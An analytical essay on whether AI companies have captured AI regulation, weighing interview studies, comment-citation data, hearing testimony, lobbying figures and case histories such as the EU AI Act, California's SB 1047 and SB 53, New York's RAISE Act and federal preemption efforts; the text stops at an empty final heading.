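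Researchers cannot tell from a law's final text why a provision was dropped. Suppose a ministry drafts an AI law that requires independent audits, then removes the requirement, as the largest labs had hoped. The ministry may have found that there are too few qualified auditors, or a new finance minister may have thought the scheme too expensive. A lab may have shown, correctly, that the audits would miss the danger they were meant to catch, which would be influence but not capture. Or the lab may have promised to build a data centre in the minister's constituency.

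To show that the fourth explanation, capture, is right, a researcher would need dated drafts, evidence that the company's action caused the change, and a standard for the public interest that does not simply restate the researcher's own politics. Emails, officials' testimony, or a comparison with a similar bill that the company ignored could provide the evidence of cause. One lost clause would not be enough, because capture means a lasting shift.

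Even what counts as the public interest is disputed. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

Scholars also disagree about which kind of law a captured government would pass. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Stigler to argue against new AI-specific laws, since the largest technology companies would probably shape them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that companies would secure weak rules or none. Anyone who suspects capture should therefore say in advance which result would confirm it, because otherwise either a strict law or a weak one could be taken as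 proof.

Private meetings make it especially hard to establish whether lobbying caused a policy outcome. An official's diary may record who came and what the meeting was about, but not what the visitor asked for. Wei and colleagues write that many firms that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private. If so, researchers who rely on public statements will misjudge what those firms wanted, and therefore whether they got it.

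### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues tried to get around this problem by asking people who work near the policy process. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees, mostly in the United States, included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

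| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Steering attention toward some problems or solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through money, computing power or appointments |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about AI systems or publicising favourable examples |
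| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical experts or famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing the coverage that policymakers read |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

Companies can set the agenda before anyone drafts a bill. One think-tank researcher described companies holding workshops for officials on which harms from AI matter most. Another interviewee said that voluntary schemes, such as Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of more capable models, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A third, who had worked in Congress, said companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them, and compared this to disputing a strategy with the army using the army's own statistics.

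Most of the interviewees did not think the industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while lawmakers are still debating the rules.

The counts are the number of interviews in which someone named a channel, and they don't measure how much it changed policy. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through referrals and personal contacts. They contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies could not give their side. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted them to mention channels they would not otherwise have thought of.

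Some of the interview answers are now out of date. The possibility that companies would use AI rules to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert said AI developers were not trying to do this because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. OpenAI and Anthropic have since commercialised theirs successfully, so that reason no longer holds. The low count for donations also predates the AI industry's spending on the 2026 elections.

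### The evidence in public comments

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it before making it final. They also ask for comments on broader questions. A company could exploit this process by submitting more technical material than officials or opponents can check, a tactic that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture".

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of corporate influence in 40 AI-related federal requests for comment, all of which had led to some government response. They began with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, secondary attachments and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

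In the study's statistical model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected number of citations by about 2.4. Tran and colleagues therefore compared commenters at equal length. They also adjusted for some organisations commenting often and some topics attracting more evidence than others. The last column below applies their ratios to the four citations the model predicts for a business comment of typical length.

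| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations in a typical-length comment |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The gap was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues say that businesses cited significantly less of every type of evidence than every other group except individuals, but in their detailed results, universities did not differ significantly from businesses in how often they cited websites, government documents or legal sources. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, but about the same number of research articles.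 Trade associations usually represent companies, so an industry may leave its legal arguments to them. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate the legal evidence the industry submits.

Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups, because an earlier study of public health comments had found this in the food industry. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but the rate did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55% of all self-citations, and of these commenters, 13 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

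These results are evidence against the idea that businesses use public comments to overwhelm AI regulators with research. Comparing comments at equal length does ignore any extra research businesses submit by writing more, and removing the extra attachments may hide research submitted that way. But the raw totals also count against the idea. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, yet they supplied 748 of the 3,812 research works cited by organisations, or about a fifth.

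Citations are an imperfect measure of information, though. A lab that describes an unpublished test of its own model may have nothing to cite, yet that test could be the information the regulator lacks. The study also puts companies of every kind in one business category, so its results don't isolate the frontier labs.

Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed any rule, because many of the requests had not led to regulation. Research on other subjects has had mixed results. The team cites work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. It also cites Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the time when agencies mentioned a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies discuss comments partly to protect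 themselves in court, so an agency's direct reply to a company may not mean the company persuaded it.

The study also doesn't cover phone calls, private meetings, campaign money or testimony. A company that expects to persuade officials in private has less reason to put effort into a public comment, so a thinly sourced comment could come from a company with little influence or from one with strong influence elsewhere.

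### Who framed the problem

Wei's interviewees named discursive power, or influence over how people understand a problem, more often than any other channel. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for it in 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators also expressed: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

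Her best example is about AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that would help address climate change and cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. If senators treat a hope as an established benefit, they may accept more risk to obtain it.

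The evidence that senators got their ideas from companies is weaker for the other two ideas. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and says that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, four months before Dally spoke at the third. Leach also quotes an executive who warned against China's approach to regulation at the fifth hearing, but Senator Chris Coons had already raised his concern about Chinese values in AI at the first. The senators could have picked up these ideas from companies before the hearings, or from newspapers, colleagues or their own experience.

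Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but that depends on who is counted as industry. Of the 21 witnesses she lists, eight represented technology companies at the time. Adding academics with industry ties and former employees brings the total to 13, but some of them, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came to warn about the technology. Only two witnesses, Altman and Amodei, ran frontier labs.

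One researcher chose and interpreted the passages, and another might have emphasised different ones. Leach argues that a belief in inevitability made Blumenthal unwilling to consider slowing AI development. But in September 2023, while the hearings were under way, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence. Blumenthal may have thought a pause was unrealistic but still wanted strict rules.

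Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied a wider range of tactics. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture, then looked for them in 100 news articles about four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common included narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and cases in which companies broke or stretched laws on competition, privacy, copyright or labour.

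That method can show which tactics journalists report, but an article about an executive complaining of red tape does not show that any official agreed. Similarly, a report that a company broke a law does not show that it got the law changed. Three of the four events were summits, where executives give speeches but no one passes legislation, so the sample probably contains more rhetoric than a sample of committee votes would. Birhane and colleagues count attempts and pressures as patterns of capture, whereas Wei and colleagues would require a harmful policy outcome.

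According to Tran and colleagues, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. In a hypothetical case, a regulator wants to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice. The company offers a test it designed, reports that its chatbot passes, and proposes that passing should be the industry standard. The regulator may then spend its time discussing the test and never decide who should pay when a patient is hurt.

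This argument describes how influence could work, and it needs the same proof as any other claim of capture. A voluntary test may be the best protection available until legislators agree on a law, and companies sometimes know best how to test their own systems.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines a third argument, that the United States must regulate AI lightly to beat China. It cites the companies' March 2025 submissions to the White House, which was preparing a national AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that differing state laws could weaken national security. Google asked for federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also invoked the rivalry with China, but partly to ask the government to build up its ability to assess powerful models.

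Politicians said much the same. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, wanted to outrace China instead of burdening developers with "European-style regulations". The documents do not show who convinced whom, and both sides may have found the argument useful. Trump's executive order of January 2025 set the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google adopted the government's wording by quoting that phrase in its later submission to the White House. But Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing already warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, so technology firms were using the argument well before Trump's order.

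Abiri mainly argues that deregulation would not secure a lasting lead in AI, because capabilities spread too quickly, and that well-designed rules need not slow innovation much. Whether he is right matters for proving capture, because a government that accepts a sound argument from a company has not been captured. His article is a legal and strategic argument, and it does not measure how much the companies' claims changed any official's decision.

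### Former officials and funded research

The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government and the industries it regulates. Wei and colleagues report that it is common in Congress, where many AI companies have hired lobbying firms that employ former staffers. One of their interviewees recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had taken a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. That suggests better access, although a company of Microsoft's size might have received two seats anyway.

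Interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door between government and AI companies mattered in early 2024. Some expected it to matter more once AI laws existed, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. An official who hopes for such a job might treat a potential employer leniently even without an offer. But banning moves between government and industry would make it harder for governments to hire the people they need who understand AI, since most of them have worked for a company.

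Studies of other industries show how researchers can test for corporate influence. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that when a US senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost about 24% of their revenue. The lobbyists' skills had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. The result does not show that the connection won any votes. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied government decisions more directly and found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. None of the AI studies discussed here includes a comparable test.

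Companies can also influence policy through the research that officials read. In ten of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, interviewees named academia as a target. Companies fund laboratories, endow professorships and control the computing power that scholars need to study large models. A former congressional staffer pointed out that a company can support people who already sincerely agree with it, making their views better known without changing anyone's mind.

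The usual question, whether funding biased a particular result, is too narrow, because a field may neglect subjects its funders would prefer to avoid even if every study in it is honest. Funding can also benefit the public, since some research on advanced models would not happen without a company's computers.

The comment data do not show how much company-funded research reaches officials. Tran and colleagues count a cited paper as a company's own work if one of its authors belongs to the company, so a university professor's study that the company paid for would count as independent university research. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The difference may reflect weaker evidence or the speed of AI research, and Tran and colleagues present it only as something to investigate further.

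### What lobbying totals measure

Technology companies lobby on a large scale in Washington and Brussels. Issue One, an American group that campaigns for political reform, reportedly put federal lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $41 million in the first half of 2026. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, used the EU's official register to estimate that the digital industry was spending about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023. Ten companies accounted for €49 million of the total.

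The two totals are not comparable, because one covers 11 companies and their associations for six months and the other covers a whole industry for a year. Neither is limited to AI. An American company lists the subjects it lobbied on but reports a single sum for all of them, so its figure may include lobbying on taxes, privacy and child safety. It does not have to report spending on advertising to the public or grants to think tanks. The EU register relies on organisations' own declarations.

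Most of the lobbying money comes from companies much larger than the independent labs. In 2024, the last year before each lab's lobbying grew to several million dollars, Meta reported $24.4 million of federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta also develops AI models, but it had spent heavily on lobbying for years because of its social networks. The industry's total is therefore a poor measure of lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic, whose interests sometimes conflict with those of the larger firms.

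In Washington and Brussels, industry lobbies on AI much more than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite an analysis by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry. Officials who hear from industry much more often than from others may come to see its concerns as the normal ones, though they may also discount arguments they have heard many times.

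None of these numbers measures the effect of lobbying, and comparing spending with results can mislead. Suppose one government plans a strict AI law, and a lab spends $10 million on lobbying that gets the law softened. Another government never plans a law, so the lab spends nothing there. The lab then faces more regulation in the country where it spent the money, even though the lobbying worked. A researcher who compared only the spending totals and the laws would conclude that lobbying had failed.

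Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the better-funded side won only slightly more often than chance. They did not conclude that money is irrelevant, because existing policy already reflects the advantages that wealthy groups won in the past. The side defending existing policy usually wins because Congress finds it hard to pass anything. The United States began with few laws specific to AI, so a company that wants to keep it that way can often win by delaying legislation. Delay may cost little and leave no new law for researchers to study.

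## Have AI laws changed in the direction the companies wanted?

When legislators do act, anyone can compare their drafts with what the companies requested in writing. The evidence of influence in each case below is rated strong, partial or absent. It is strong if a company made a dated request, the text then changed to match it, and someone in charge of the text attributed the change to the request. It is partial if the text changed as the company wanted but others wanted the same change, or if the company got only some of what it asked for. Otherwise, it is absent. Even strong evidence of influence would not establish capture, because the change may have improved the law.

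### OpenAI and the high-risk label

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, added one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable.

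In 2022 EU legislators were considering whether general-purpose systems should count as high-risk. OpenAI raised its concerns with Commission officials in June and sent the Commission and Council a seven-page white paper in September, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), which drew on documents released under freedom of information rules. The company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk "by itself". It wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also sought exceptions for minor tasks in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

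Parliament's text of June 2023 met all three requests. It left out the amendment, gave "foundation models" a separate and shorter list of duties, and exempted systems that only assist a human decision. This text was Parliament's position for its negotiations with the Council, although Perrigo calls it the final text. The law adopted in 2024 still has no blanket high-risk label for general-purpose models and exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision.

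"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But the evidence that OpenAI's lobbying caused this is partial. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, and the member states put a similar exemption for minor tasks in their own draft in December 2022. The amendment also had an obvious flaw, since it could have made a chatbot high-risk for writing a convincing birthday poem.

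### Mistral, three governments and foundation models

By autumn 2023 Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, favoured two tiers of rules for foundation models. The most powerful models would face stricter requirements, including adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards.

Mistral's Arthur Mensch objected to any regulation of models. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote that November (quoted in Willison 2023). He compared a model to the programming language C, which nobody regulates although people write malware in it. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, made the same argument in its lobbying papers. Its representatives met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).

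Fortune (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy then rejected the two-tier plan, which threw the negotiations into disarray. They circulated a joint paper on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow a code of conduct, with no sanctions at first (The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*).

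Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory says that the negotiators deleted most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights, and that lobbying by the two start-ups "tipped the scales".

But the three governments did not get their main demand. Under the adopted law, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These rules are closer to Spain's plan than to the joint paper. The threshold did suit Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in early 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded it.

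The evidence about what moved the French government is suggestive. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, wrote after a dinner with Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory connects this to the AI Act, but the post it quotes doesn't identify the announcement. Mensch later called the Act "perfectly manageable", which could mean that he had shaped it or only that he could no longer stop it. Mistral was also negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, so the American company may have benefited from arguments about European champions.

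Given Mistral's close ties to the French state and France's long habit of backing national champions, the company probably helped to lighten the EU's AI rules, but it did not prevent them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

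### The code of practice

The Act states the duties of developers of general-purpose AI only briefly, so independent experts drafted a code of practice to explain how a company can meet them. Companies, academics and campaigners commented on each draft. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign.

Meta called the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper in early 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Under the third draft, developers of the most powerful models no longer had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, which was moved to a list of optional risks. Corporate Europe Observatory and a second NGO concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process (Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive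 lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the final code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act, so it evidently did not get the code it wanted. The drafts became less demanding after companies complained. This is partial evidence of influence, but the code was voluntary, so the experts also had to make it acceptable enough for companies to sign.

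### The Omnibus and the stopped clock

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

In November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and legislators adopted it the following summer. High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing moved back 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys moved back a year, to August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models continued on schedule, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out.

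The companies therefore got about two-thirds of the delay they wanted for most high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties mostly affect firms that sell AI for a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, while the general-purpose rules are aimed at labs. The Omnibus gave the labs little on those rules. It also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which can now inspect companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations.

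The companies were not alone in wanting a delay. Sweden's prime minister had asked for a pause, and Washington had criticised the law, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and several countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. Without finished standards, firms cannot easily show that they comply.

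The evidence of corporate influence is partial. Legislators changed the Commission's proposal in both directions. They added a ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without consent, and restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias (Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026). The Commission had wanted to abolish companies' duty to train staff in using AI, but legislators kept a softer version (Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real".

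### California tries twice

California's SB 1047 is the clearest evidence that a lab changed the text of a bill. An early version of the 2024 bill would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to adopt safety plans. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue a company over inadequate precautions before anyone was hurt, and created a new state agency for frontier models.

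In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly for catastrophes they caused rather than for inadequate precautions, and it opposed creating a new agency. In August legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, publicly credited Anthropic with several of the amendments. The dated request, the matching changes and Wiener's statement are strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill.

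Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, also supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers out of California.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large models, even when used for harmless purposes, and ignored small ones used in dangerous settings. OpenAI, Google and Meta got the result they wanted, but so did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, and several prominent AI researchers. There is only partial evidence that the companies caused the veto.

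Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later. It makes developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU code of practice or agreed to federal testing. Legislators only let state officials accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of California's rules on reporting incidents. A late amendment also removed a requirement for independent audits, which technology companies had resisted in other bills. Trade groups including the Consumer Technology Association still lobbied against the bill. The industry seems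 to have weakened SB 53, but California now regulates the labs, which it did not do before, so the evidence is again partial.

### New York rewrites its own law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, the bill banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups opposed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried publicly that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

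Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. They also removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's usual 15 days, and New York created an office to oversee the companies. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

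The final New York law suited the labs because it was lighter than the original bill and largely matched California's SB 53, which they already had to follow. Governor Hochul had her own reasons to want a match, since two large states with similar rules are better placed to resist a federal override. The evidence is partial. Once California had passed SB 53, companies could ask other states to copy an existing law rather than pass none, which is an easier request for a governor to accept.

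### Colorado, Connecticut and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). xAI's lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Polis had asked legislators to revise the law from the day he signed the 2024 version, so the case is only partial evidence of company influence.

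The industry failed to stop a broad AI bill, SB 5, in Connecticut. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, opposed the bill at a hearing and later asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A federal objection helped defeat Utah's HB 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed the bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). No lab is reported to have asked the White House to write, so the case shows federal power over a state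 rather than corporate power over either government.

### One national rulebook

By March 2025, Google and OpenAI had asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2026, policy analysts said major firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

The industry came close to getting the change it wanted in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* as too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, played a key role in defeating it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

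President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. A company cannot safely ignore a state law just because the president opposes it, so these measures helped the industry much less than a statute would have.

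In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, though states could still regulate its use. In exchange, the largest labs would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers opposed the three-year ban.

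The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among the co-sponsors, was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan released an outline that would replace this with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one. If a federal law gave labs 15 days to report an incident, New York might lose its 72-hour deadline under the July bill but would keep it under a floor. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

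A federal floor that states could exceed would defeat much of the purpose of a single rulebook. CCIA estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from assumed faster AI adoption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

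The companies had therefore not obtained a federal statute preempting state AI laws. The administration's measures favored them, but the president and his advisers also had their own reason to act, because they believed state laws would slow the country down in its race with China. The measures are partial evidence that the companies influenced the executive branch, but not that they changed the law.

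### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page "morally binding" commitment. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Others, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

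The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

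The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether the government will ever require any of this, stating only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in the future (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

The accord has no penalties or deadline and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's promise of outside audits goes further than SB 53, which had dropped its audit requirement by the time it passed. But breaking the accord would bring only embarrassment, not the fine a company could face under SB 53. The accord does not override any state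 law, so the labs gained no relief from California or New York.

Trump had generally opposed rules that might slow AI (Kumar, 2026, *Trump's AI summit*). No stricter draft of the accord has been published, so there is no evidence that the labs influenced its terms.

### Why a company asks for rules

Some labs have asked for laws with penalties. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the day before the accord Amodei gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks, according to Görgen.

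One explanation is that the executives believe what they say about the dangers. A careful lab can lose customers to a less careful one, and a law that binds both removes that disadvantage. The other explanation is that large companies want rules that suit them. A licence or an audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company, so it hurts a small one more. If complying cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of revenue for a lab earning $65 billion, but 20% for a start-up earning $100 million.

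The details of the laws don't fit that second explanation well. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts the start-up completely. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would not want such a threshold, and Clark complained that the original RAISE Act might burden them. However, Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices it and other labs already followed. Supporting a law that required so little change from Anthropic is weak evidence of sacrifice, and the law could still be expensive for a large competitor that had been less careful.

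OpenAI's record in Europe gives more reason for suspicion. In the month that Altman asked senators for licences, he also said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the warning. In its white paper, OpenAI had suggested that its own precautions should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI could fairly answer that supporting licences for powerful future models is consistent with wanting much less paperwork for GPT-3. But then a company's general call for regulation is a poor guide to which laws it will accept.

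A company can have both motives for the same request. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. A lab might want outside experts to check its work for safety, or want the legal protection, or both. The value of such a certificate depends on the auditors, and another bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body since July 2026, according to Görgen. Altman told his employees that the labs would have to create it without the government. The labs may have given up waiting for legislators, or may prefer to write the rules themselves.

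A lab's support for a binding rule is more telling if the rule would cost it money and the lab keeps supporting it without getting anything in return. Anthropic partly met that standard when it opposed the proposed 2025 ban on state laws, which would have spared it state regulation for ten years. Its support for SB 1047 is weaker evidence, because it came only after legislators had removed some of the provisions Anthropic disliked most.

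### The cases together

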